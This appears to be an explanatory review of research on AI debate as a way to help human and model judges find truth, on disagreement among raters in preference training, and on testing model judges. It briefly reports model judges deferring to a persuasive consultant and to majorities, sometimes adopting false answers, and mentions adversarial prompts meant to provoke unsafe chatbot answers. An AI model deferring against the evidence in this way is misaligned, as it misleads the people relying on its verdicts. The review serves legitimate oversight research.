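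The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness. The consultancy sessions came first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges, who now had practice, for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges weren't much more accurate before the debates than the full group had been before consultancy, so the selection probably didn't favour people who knew more, but it may have favoured people who were better at weighing arguments. This problem could distort the 10-point gap between debate and consultancy more than the 7-point gain during debate. But the study had no control group that simply thought about the claims again, and 448 sessions from 51 people provide less information than 448 independent judgements.

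The version that Rahman and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, adds claims about climate change. It reports an advantage of 4 to 10 points for debate over consultancy across the two subjects, so the advantage was apparently smaller on climate.

### False beliefs about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues avoided the problem of order by showing each person only one debate or consultancy. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics. For supersonic aircraft, participants first said whether they thought humans had built any that worked reliably, then chose between two more specific statements about the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Participants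 then read a debate about the two statements and chose again.

The study had 507 human participants, but the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% was measured among only 92 of them. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way (*p* = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests). Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

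The starting score of 41.3% is below chance because people with a false general belief tended to choose the false specific statement that fit it. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked, for example, will tend to choose the statement about abandoned research. Only nine of the 45 people with a false general belief (20%) chose the true specific statement. Of the 47 with a correct general belief, 29 (62%) chose it, which was too few to raise the overall score to 50%, because they still had to choose between two unfamiliar statements.

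Part of the low start was probably due to chance. In the other four conditions, people with false beliefs began at 30% to 38% accuracy, and overall accuracy began at 50% to 52%. In two of those conditions, people also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Combining them with the original 92 people gives 324, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. That 10-point gain is probably a better estimate than the published 16 points, and is much less likely to be due to chance. For the original 92 alone, the final accuracy of 57.6% isn't significantly higher than the 50% expected from guessing, or than the 48.8% after consultancy.

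Debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44% among the 45 people who began with a false belief, but most of them were still wrong afterwards. The rules may have made the false side easier to beat. Each debater had to argue from the general belief that matched its side, so the one defending the false statement had to claim that reliable supersonic aircraft didn't exist. Its opponent could reply that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. A debater free to choose its own arguments could have admitted this and disputed only what the American government did.

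Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly above chance. The researchers take the similarity to 57.6% as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +13 points, so much of the benefit could have been lost.

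### Voting and discussion among people

The best human result came from combining the votes of judges who never met. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 participants into 72 panels of three, grouping people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Both gains were significant (*p* = 0.028), but after the debate the two counting methods differed by only two correct panels out of 72.

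Weighting by confidence is reasonable here because confident judges were right more often. In the two groups that the researchers checked, judges were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. Plain voting did about as well as the jury theorem predicts, which is 63% for three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time. These panels reuse answers already counted above, so they aren't independent evidence that debate helps.

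Talking to other judges didn't help. In one condition, 127 people discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person talked with two language models that had been assigned opposite sides, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

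### Giving a model a false belief

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 decisions from model judges. Because most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, the researchers induced beliefs in them. They mainly used a prompt that stated a true or false general belief and told the judge to respond authentically from that perspective. In a later prompt, they told the judge to ignore its general knowledge but allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

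With three small open models, they also tried changing the model's internal activity. They had the model answer questions as various characters, such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying, and found the direction *v* that separated each character's activity from the ordinary assistant's. They then adjusted the activity *h* at several layers:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

If the activity in the direction *v* is below the threshold τ, the formula raises it to τ, and otherwise it changes nothing. For example, with τ = 2 and *h* · *v* = 0.5, it adds 1.5*v*. This method induced false beliefs only weakly in two of the models, Llama and Qwen, which chose the false statement 34% and 37% of the time, compared with 75% and 55% when the prompt stated the false belief.

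The table gives each judge's accuracy before and after a debate. The last two columns use the prompt alone.

| Judge | No induced belief | True belief in prompt | False belief in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
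| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 81.0% → 70.0% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 77.0% → 62.0% | 11.3% → 17.5% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, debate strengthened whichever belief the prompt had given them. Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude, moving its accuracy towards 50% whether its assigned belief was true or false, which suggests that it deferred to the consultant. Averaged over true and false beliefs, debate significantly improved accuracy only for GPT-4o (by 7 points) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (by 10).

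It's hard to say how much of this reflects belief. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, a model that sticks to a false statement after a good debate may just be following the instruction to answer from that perspective. The people in the study had no such instruction.

A simpler explanation for the small models' losses is that these judges strongly favoured whichever argument came first. Without an induced belief, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. The average over both orders therefore reflects position bias more than these models' ability to follow an argument.

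### Panels of models

The model panels had three or seven judges. A narrow majority of each panel received the same belief, which was true in half of the panels and false in the rest. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a majority vote after the debate was right 95.5% of the time when two judges had the true belief and 12.1% when two had the false one. The overall accuracy of 53.8% is close to one half mainly because the researchers used equal numbers of each kind of panel.

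Expanding these panels to seven judges made no significant difference. Laddha and colleagues give a formula that helps to explain this. If each of *K* judges is wrong with probability ε and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

ε(1 − ε) × (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) / *K*

Going from three judges to seven cuts the last factor from 0.33 to 0.14 if their errors are independent, but only from 0.67 to 0.57 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

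When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude discuss each debate, and the copies had to settle on one answer, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (*p* = 0.022). Most of the loss came from panels where two judges had the true belief. But the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong. That rule could account for most of the drop, so the result is weak evidence that the discussions led judges to adopt false answers.

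Judges tended to give way to the majority. When they didn't have to agree, 25% of those in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When they had to agree, 54% and 5% did. In three-judge panels, 25.8% of minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer, while 17.7% of those with the false belief adopted it. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may therefore be more persuasive than right ones among identical judges, but the difference wasn't significant.

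Discussion without forced agreement made seven-judge panels more accurate only when the panels were diverse. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed five models (*p* = 0.006), but didn't change significantly in panels of seven Claude judges (50.9% to 48.1%). In the diverse panels, judges in the minority were more likely to change their answers if they held the false belief (27.8%) than if they held the true one (11.1%).

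The cause could be something other than a variety of views. The diverse judges had different demographic descriptions in their prompts and different underlying models, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. They were also more accurate before the debate (61.3% compared with 50.5%), which suggests that some of them resisted the false belief and could pass on what they knew. Their final accuracy was only 3 points higher than before they had read anything. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting with diverse panels, so it's unclear whether the discussion was better than counting those judges' votes.

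### Whether models can replace human judges

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the benefits of debate extend to model judges. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After debates, these persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that persona judges could help supervise advanced models, but Carro and colleagues warn against assuming that model judges benefit from debate as people do.

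Much of the conflict arises because Rahman and colleagues emphasise the judge's final accuracy, while Carro and colleagues emphasise how much the debate improved it. By the first measure, models also did well in the later study. Without induced beliefs, all five of the larger models finished with between 79% and 96% accuracy, well above the human judges. But they were already at least 85% accurate before the debates. A model that already knows the answer is a poor stand-in for a supervisor who doesn't, however accurate its verdicts are. GPT-4o may also have known many of the COVID-19 answers from its training, so the 78.5% doesn't show how much it learned from the debates.

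Personas also didn't make GPT-4o better at imitating human judges in debates. It gave the same verdict as the human judge 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. Two independent judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% would agree on about 61% of claims by chance. In consultancy, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. Personas may improve accuracy, for reasons the study doesn't establish, but after a debate they don't predict what a particular sort of person would decide.

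The prompts probably account for some of the remaining difference. Rahman and colleagues' prompts described a whole person with a list of opinions. Carro and colleagues gave the judge one belief about the topic and told it not to use its general knowledge, which is more likely to suppress a right answer. Neither method reproduces a person who has held a belief for years and has reasons for it.

### Who decided the right answers

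Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o screen the claims in their fact-checked dataset, partly to remove any that were vague or likely to go out of date, and then made the final selection by hand. Some of the remaining claims can still be read in more than one way. One is that people who don't feel ill play "only a minor role" in spreading the virus. Two experts could accept the same estimate of that role but disagree about whether to call it minor.

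Carro and colleagues took their true statements from sources such as NASA and wrote the false ones themselves. No specialists checked them. On 3D bioprinting, the supposedly correct general belief is that the technology has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", and the false one is that nobody has achieved this yet. A specialist could reasonably choose the second, because printing living tissue is far from printing a working kidney. Carro and colleagues would then have classed that specialist as holding a false belief.

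The accuracy figures depend on the more specific statements, which are often easier to check. For example, one bioprinting question is whether a joint project of the US Army and the University of Hawai'i aims to treat injured soldiers or manufacture equipment. A doubtful general statement therefore affects which judges are classed as correct or mistaken more than it affects overall accuracy.

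## What preference training learns from raters who disagree

Carro and colleagues could exclude questions that have no correct answer from their debate experiments, but developers who train a model on human preferences can't, because users ask such questions and each rater's choice affects the reward.

### How often raters disagree

Many preference datasets contain only one rating per item, so they cannot show where raters disagree. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They excluded 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" made the verdict unsafe. Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Safety experts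 also labelled every conversation, and they disagreed with the raters' majority verdict on 34% of them. The experts said unsafe where the majority said safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

Disagreement is also common on ordinary requests. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets whose makers had published only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. The public version of HelpSteer2 also left out the pairs with the most disagreement. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them felt strongly, which was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

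These percentages depend partly on the number of raters. If each rater independently picked the less popular answer 10% of the time, four raters would not all agree on 34% of pairs. Pairs where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other are better evidence of real division. They made up 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) sought out contested subjects for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial in their community. Participants saw up to four models' answers to their first message and rated each on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In the American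 sample, the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected from picking one of four answers at random, but people still preferred another model more than half the time.

### What they disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
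|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| One answer complied, the other refused | 5% | 4% |

The percentages are rough, because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa just under 0.6). Still, most of these disputes have little to do with deep values. When someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, some raters prefer a 53-word answer and others prefer a 356-word one. A developer can often settle that by letting users choose a length. Disputes over refusals, such as the one about the request for a satire of a religion, are rarer in ordinary use,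 and no formatting option will settle them.

Some raters also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, each pair rated by one person. In 136 pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the scores for differently worded versions of the same request differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

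Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings express no settled preference, and that researchers should check for one before deciding how to combine people's views. When they applied this check to PluriHarms by removing the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters had scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Part of that difference may be arithmetic, since a rater who gives nearly everything a high score has little room to be inconsistent. They leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

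### How far group membership explains it

If disagreement depended on age, sex, race or country, developers could predict it from a short questionnaire. The evidence that it does is mixed. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) measured how well demographics predicted ratings in several datasets. Agreement on the DICES conversations was low (0.24 after correcting for chance), but demographics predicted little of the disagreement. In a much larger toxicity dataset, agreement was about as low (0.27), and age was a strong predictor. Raters agreed more about politeness (0.44), yet race had a strong effect on their ratings. Low agreement therefore doesn't reliably indicate that demographic groups rate differently.

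Other studies have mixed findings on how much raters' identity matters. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that the effect of one demographic or psychological trait on harm ratings depends on the rater's other traits. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly from the United States and Britain, chose between two ways of acting in everyday situations, and the demographic groups favoured each behavioural trait at similar rates. The survey *Beyond Consensus* reports that identity matters more on socially charged tasks than on tasks like judging whether two words are similar, and that adding demographics to a model of the raters may improve it very little.

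Even a clear difference between groups can be useless for predicting individuals' answers. Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of an equally large group would allow the satire. Someone who predicts "allow" for everybody is right 60% of the time. Knowing each person's group doesn't improve this, because even the best guess is right for only 70% of the first group and 50% of the second.

A panel's demographic makeup affects who gains and loses from its decisions. Kirk and colleagues simulated small panels that each chose one model for everyone. Compared with representative panels of 100 Americans, panels of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the American sample slightly better overall but left non-white participants worse off. When the researchers ranked models using only participants from one region, some models also moved up or down by as many as seven places. Those shifts are less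 certain, because random samples of 100 people also reshuffled the top ten.

The largest survey found wide variation in preferences within every country it covered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Participants chose among answers that leaned towards religious tradition or secular reasoning, or towards security or self-expression. Every country had substantial numbers of people with each combination of these preferences, so training a separate model for each country would leave most of the disagreement in place.

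### From choices to a reward

The usual way to turn comparisons into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each answer a number *r*, its reward, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' choices as likely as possible under the formula.

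If 60% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. This is the right summary if all the raters are unsure and each would choose A six times out of ten. But the model also learns 0.405 if six raters in ten would always choose A and the other four would always choose B. When each rater compares the pair once, the two situations produce the same data, so no analysis can separate them. Asking each rater twice would help, because unsure raters would repeat their choice 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) and committed raters would repeat it every time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that two comparisons per rater can, under mild conditions, reveal how many people hold each set of preferences.

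The difference between the two situations matters more once training begins. In the standard theory, a model that has finished training produces each answer with a probability proportional to

(probability before training) × e^(β*r*)

where β sets how strongly training favours high rewards over staying close to the original model. If A and B were equally likely before, the odds afterwards are 1.5^β to 1. With β = 1, the model gives answer A 60% of the time, the same as the raters. With β = 10 it gives A 98% of the time. If everyone was unsure, that costs nobody much. If the raters were split into two camps, four people in ten almost never get the answer they want.

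### How the majority's favourite can lose

With three or more answers, the highest reward doesn't always go to the answer that most people prefer. Suppose a user asks for the satire and raters compare three replies. A is the satire, B is a refusal with an explanation, and C is a clumsier refusal. Suppose 60% of raters rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
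|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (writes the satire) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B (declines) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C (declines clumsily) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

A beats each of the others by a clear majority. But because everyone prefers B to C, B has the highest average win rate and receives the highest reward. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these rewards imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. Training would push the model towards declining.

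Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general. If raters compare random pairs of answers, and the reward model can give each answer any score, it ranks the answers by their average win rate. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method that gives an option a point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. At the best fit, an answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, must equal its average win rate in the data. Raising an answer's reward always raises its predicted average, so the answer with the higher average must have the higher reward. The predicted averages match the data even when the predictions for individual pairs are wrong, as they are for A and B.

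A Borda count tends to favour answers that few people dislike. That can be a sensible compromise, but critics say it rewards blandness. A more practical problem is that the result depends on which other answers are in the comparison. In the satire example, C is only a worse version of B, but A would win if C were removed. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so a view can gain reward because the model repeated it, whatever the raters think of it.

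Developers can also change the winner without meaning to. Many reduce the ratings of each pair to a majority label before they train the reward model. Then A wins both of its comparisons and comes first, and the 40% who ranked it last have no effect. Halpern and colleagues point out that this amounts to a different voting method, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

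The theorem describes an ideal reward model with unlimited data. A real one has to score answers it has never seen, so it can't adjust each score separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, because of this limit, a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer below another even when every rater preferred the lower-ranked one.

### What social choice theory adds

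Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its best-known result, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, explains why replacing the Borda count won't remove every problem. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He required that if everyone prefers A to B, the group does too, and that whether the group places A above B depends only on how individuals compare those two. He proved that only dictatorships, in which the group ranking always follows one person's preferences, meet these requirements.

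The Borda count gives up the last condition, which is why removing C can change the order of A and B. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, conclude from Arrow's theorem and the work that followed it that any acceptable rule for combining rankings has to relax that condition to some extent. This leaves many rules to choose from, and they can disagree completely. In an example from the paper, 23 people rank three options:

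| Number of people | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third | C | B | A | B | A |

C wins the Borda count, but A wins an instant run-off, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place rankings and then counts again. The head-to-head majorities form a cycle, since A beats B 12 to 11, B beats C 13 to 10, and C beats A 15 to 8. A third method, ranked pairs, ignores the narrowest of these majorities and elects B.

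A model can avoid breaking such a circle arbitrarily by varying its answer. Halpern and colleagues describe methods for training a model toward a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average. For these 23 people, the model would answer B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. But when one option beats every other, as A does in the satire example, the model always gives that option and again never gives the answer the minority prefers.

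None of these rules accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admission and asks users whether they want to hear about a grant for low-income families. Most users are well off and would rather not. For the few who need the grant, the information could determine whether they can afford to study. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can always identify the answer with the greater average benefit.

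Asking for ratings on a scale gives some of this information, but it also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In another of Conitzer and colleagues' examples, two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. An honest rating from the third would make the average 5, but a rating of 0 would bring it down to 4, closer to that rater's own view. Using the median would remove the incentive here, since the result is 6 either way, but it would ignore how strongly the third rater objects. Comparisons have the same problem, because people can also gain from misreporting their preferences under a Borda count.

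### Learning a spread of rewards

One proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions, one that predicts an average and a variance, and another that predicts the probability of each of several possible scores. Developers are meant to treat a wide spread as a sign that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, affects how people judge the answer.

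They tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, with no labels showing which criterion applied. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. The ordinary reward model did so 25.1% of the time, and the two new versions 30.5% and 32.1%. The new versions did better than the ordinary model only when the researchers ranked answers by the very bottom of the predicted range, which cut the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy at recognising helpful answers was about two percentage points lower than the ordinary model's.

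That test is only indirect evidence about people with different values, because its disagreement came from two sets of instructions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on real raters. They gave reward models one pair of responses that raters strongly disputed and one on which raters agreed, and measured how often the models could identify the disputed pair. Guessing would score 50%. Ordinary reward models scored between 40% and 49%, even when the training data included every rater's choice. The researchers' own model, which learned from the strength of each preference and from ties, scored 61.5% on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual choices about as well as the ordinary models. A version that predicted the full range of five-point scores reached 64.8% on HelpSteer2.

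That is an improvement, but too weak to rely on for any single answer. A developer also has to decide how to use the spread. Ranking by the bottom of the range made sense for requests designed to produce harmful answers. If the developer ranked the satire that way, a few strong objections could make the model refuse everyone. If the developer ranked by the average, the spread would have no effect.

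### Separate rewards for separate groups

The other main remedy is to train several reward models, each for people with similar preferences. Developers can group raters by demographics or by how they have rated other answers. Halpern and colleagues also describe a method that fits a small set of reward models without grouping raters, so that the models' combined choices reproduce the splits among the raters. Grouping people by their past ratings seems more promising than using demographics, which predict some ratings poorly, but it requires many ratings from each person, and the median participant in PRISM made only 19 comparisons.

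Separate rewards also can't capture a preference for an answer that raters never saw. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when a model wrote four answers to the same everyday prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained one that reflected traditional values. Raters who see four secular answers may appear to agree when some would have preferred something else.

The researchers tested how much this matters by having GPT-4o choose between answers as someone with a particular set of values would, then training models on those choices. Models trained on choices between the original PRISM answers beat their untrained versions only slightly more often than chance. When one model instead wrote four answers together and was told to make them represent diverse values, the trained models won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The same AI judge supplied the preferences and scored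 the results, so these figures don't measure how satisfied real people would be. But both conditions used the same judge, so the difference must have come from the answers it could choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used answers written together in this way to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, with at least ten raters on 2,582 of the prompts.

Even with a reward model for each group, someone still has to decide how to combine them. Suppose the 60% would give the satire 10 out of 10 and a refusal 4, while the 40% would give the satire 2 and a refusal 9. The weighted average is higher for writing the satire (6.8 against 6.0). A rule that protects the least satisfied group favours refusing, because the lowest group score is then 4 instead of 2. A model that followed each group in proportion to its size would write the satire for a random 60% of users.

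Giving each user a model that suits them avoids this choice for private conversations, although Halpern and colleagues warn that it could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. This approach doesn't work for decisions that apply to everyone. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a government that wants a single system for all its citizens.

Even the average in the satire example assumes that the two groups' scores are on the same scale, and Bradley-Terry rewards generally aren't. A group that prefers one answer by 95% to 5% has a reward difference of 2.94, while a group that prefers the other by 60% to 40% has a difference of 0.405. If a developer averages the two, each member of the first group has about seven times as much influence because the group agrees more, even if its members care no more about the answer than the second group's do.

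## Testing a model judge when the human raters disagree

Before a model judge replaces human raters, developers usually check its verdicts against theirs. Several people rate each item in a test set, and each may give only one answer. The developers treat the majority answer as the correct label and count how often the judge matches it, sometimes correcting for chance agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa. This makes sense if every item has one right answer and the raters' mistakes are random. If the raters disagree for other reasons, the majority label leaves out much of what they think.

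### One remark and ten raters

Suppose ten people rate the remark "You'd have to be an idiot to vote for that bill". Six choose "toxic" and four choose "not toxic", so the majority label is "toxic", just as it would be if all ten had agreed. A judge that answers "not toxic" gets no credit, although four of the ten raters gave the same answer. The label also depends on who takes part. Of the 120 possible groups of three raters from these ten, 40 would have produced the opposite label.

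Recording the six-to-four split would help, but it still wouldn't show whether the raters thought the other answer was wrong. All of these groups could have cast the same votes:

| What the ten raters find reasonable | Accept "toxic" | Accept "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Six accept only "toxic", four only "not toxic" | 6 | 4 |
| Six accept only "toxic", four accept both | 10 | 4 |
| Six accept both, four accept only "not toxic" | 6 | 10 |
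| All ten accept both | 10 | 10 |

In the second group, everyone could accept a moderator removing the remark as toxic, while in the third, everyone could accept leaving it up.

### Asking for every reasonable answer

Guerdan and colleagues, whose term for this problem is rating indeterminacy, call the usual format forced choice. They recommend collecting response sets instead, where each rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. Leaving careless errors aside, the two formats are related like this:

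share choosing "toxic" = share accepting only "toxic" + *p* × share accepting both

Here *p* is the chance that a rater who accepts both answers picks "toxic" when the form allows only one. Infinitely many combinations of *p* and the raters' actual views fit the same votes. If 30% of raters accept only "toxic", 50% accept both and *p* is 0.6, then 60% choose "toxic". The result is also 60% if 10% accept only "toxic", 50% accept both and *p* is 1.

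Model judges also have to pick one answer when they find both reasonable, and they may not pick the way people do. This can reverse the ranking of two judges. Suppose 70 of 100 comments are clear and 30 are borderline. On the borderline ones, people accept both answers but give the writer the benefit of the doubt and pick "not toxic". Judge A accepts the same answers as people on all 100 comments, but picks "toxic" for the borderline ones. Judge B accepts only "not toxic" on the borderline comments and also gets ten of the clear ones wrong.

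Judge B matches 90 labels by forced choice, and judge A matches only 70. Suppose a moderator wants to remove every comment that people could reasonably call toxic. With response sets, judge A makes the right decision on all 100 comments, and judge B on 60.

Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals using nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. They ran each judge repeatedly in both formats and found that the judges differed widely in how they chose one answer when more than one was reasonable. When a judge had rated a summary "not fluent", the chance that it would also accept "fluent" as a reasonable answer ranged from 10% to 53% across judges.

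They then picked the best judge by each measure of agreement and tested how well each one decided which outputs to block and estimated how common a property was. Judges picked by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges picked with response sets. In one case, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked highest for rating fluency on a forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

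The 31% is a worst case, and on some tasks the usual method picked the right judge. The figure also depends on an assumption, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers had to assume how often people who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values based on their measurements of the judges, and applied each value to every item in a task. The experiment therefore shows how poorly the usual method could perform, but its performance with real raters is still unknown.

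The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters when to use it. Where that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's error by adding up the squared differences between how often people and the judge accept each answer. In the second group in the table, everyone accepts "toxic" and 40% accept "not toxic". A judge that accepts them 90% and 30% of the time has an error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A judge that always accepts "toxic" and never accepts "not toxic" has an error of 0.4² = 0.16, although its verdict matches the majority label every time.

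Response sets take raters more effort, but a developer with an old dataset may not need many of them. In the experiments, collecting both formats for 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. If only forced choices exist, the researchers recommend comparing the whole split of votes, for instance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ (share of people choosing an answer) × ln(share of people / share of the judge's runs)

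The KL divergence between the human raters' split and the judge's split is zero when the two are identical. If 60% of people choose "toxic", a judge that chooses it in 90% of its runs scores 0.31 and a judge that chooses it in 45% scores 0.05. The second judge is much closer to the people, even though its majority verdict is the opposite of theirs.

Response sets, in which raters mark every answer they find reasonable, don't help when people accept only their own answer. If six raters think an assistant should write a satire of a religion, four think it should decline, and nobody finds the other answer reasonable, the response sets contain the same information as forced choices. How well a judge agrees with people then depends on which people the developer asked.

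### One judge and two panels

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much a model judge's measured agreement with humans can depend on which humans did the rating. The study uses SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, and the dataset records the two groups' ratings separately. Narayanan had a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters rate the same summaries. Its scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, depending on the quality rated, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average.

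Careless crowdworkers are an unlikely explanation for the judge's low correlation with the crowd, since each crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four. A weak judge also doesn't seem to explain it, because the experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07. Larger judges agreed more with the experts but not with the crowd. From the smallest Qwen model to one 64 times its size, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

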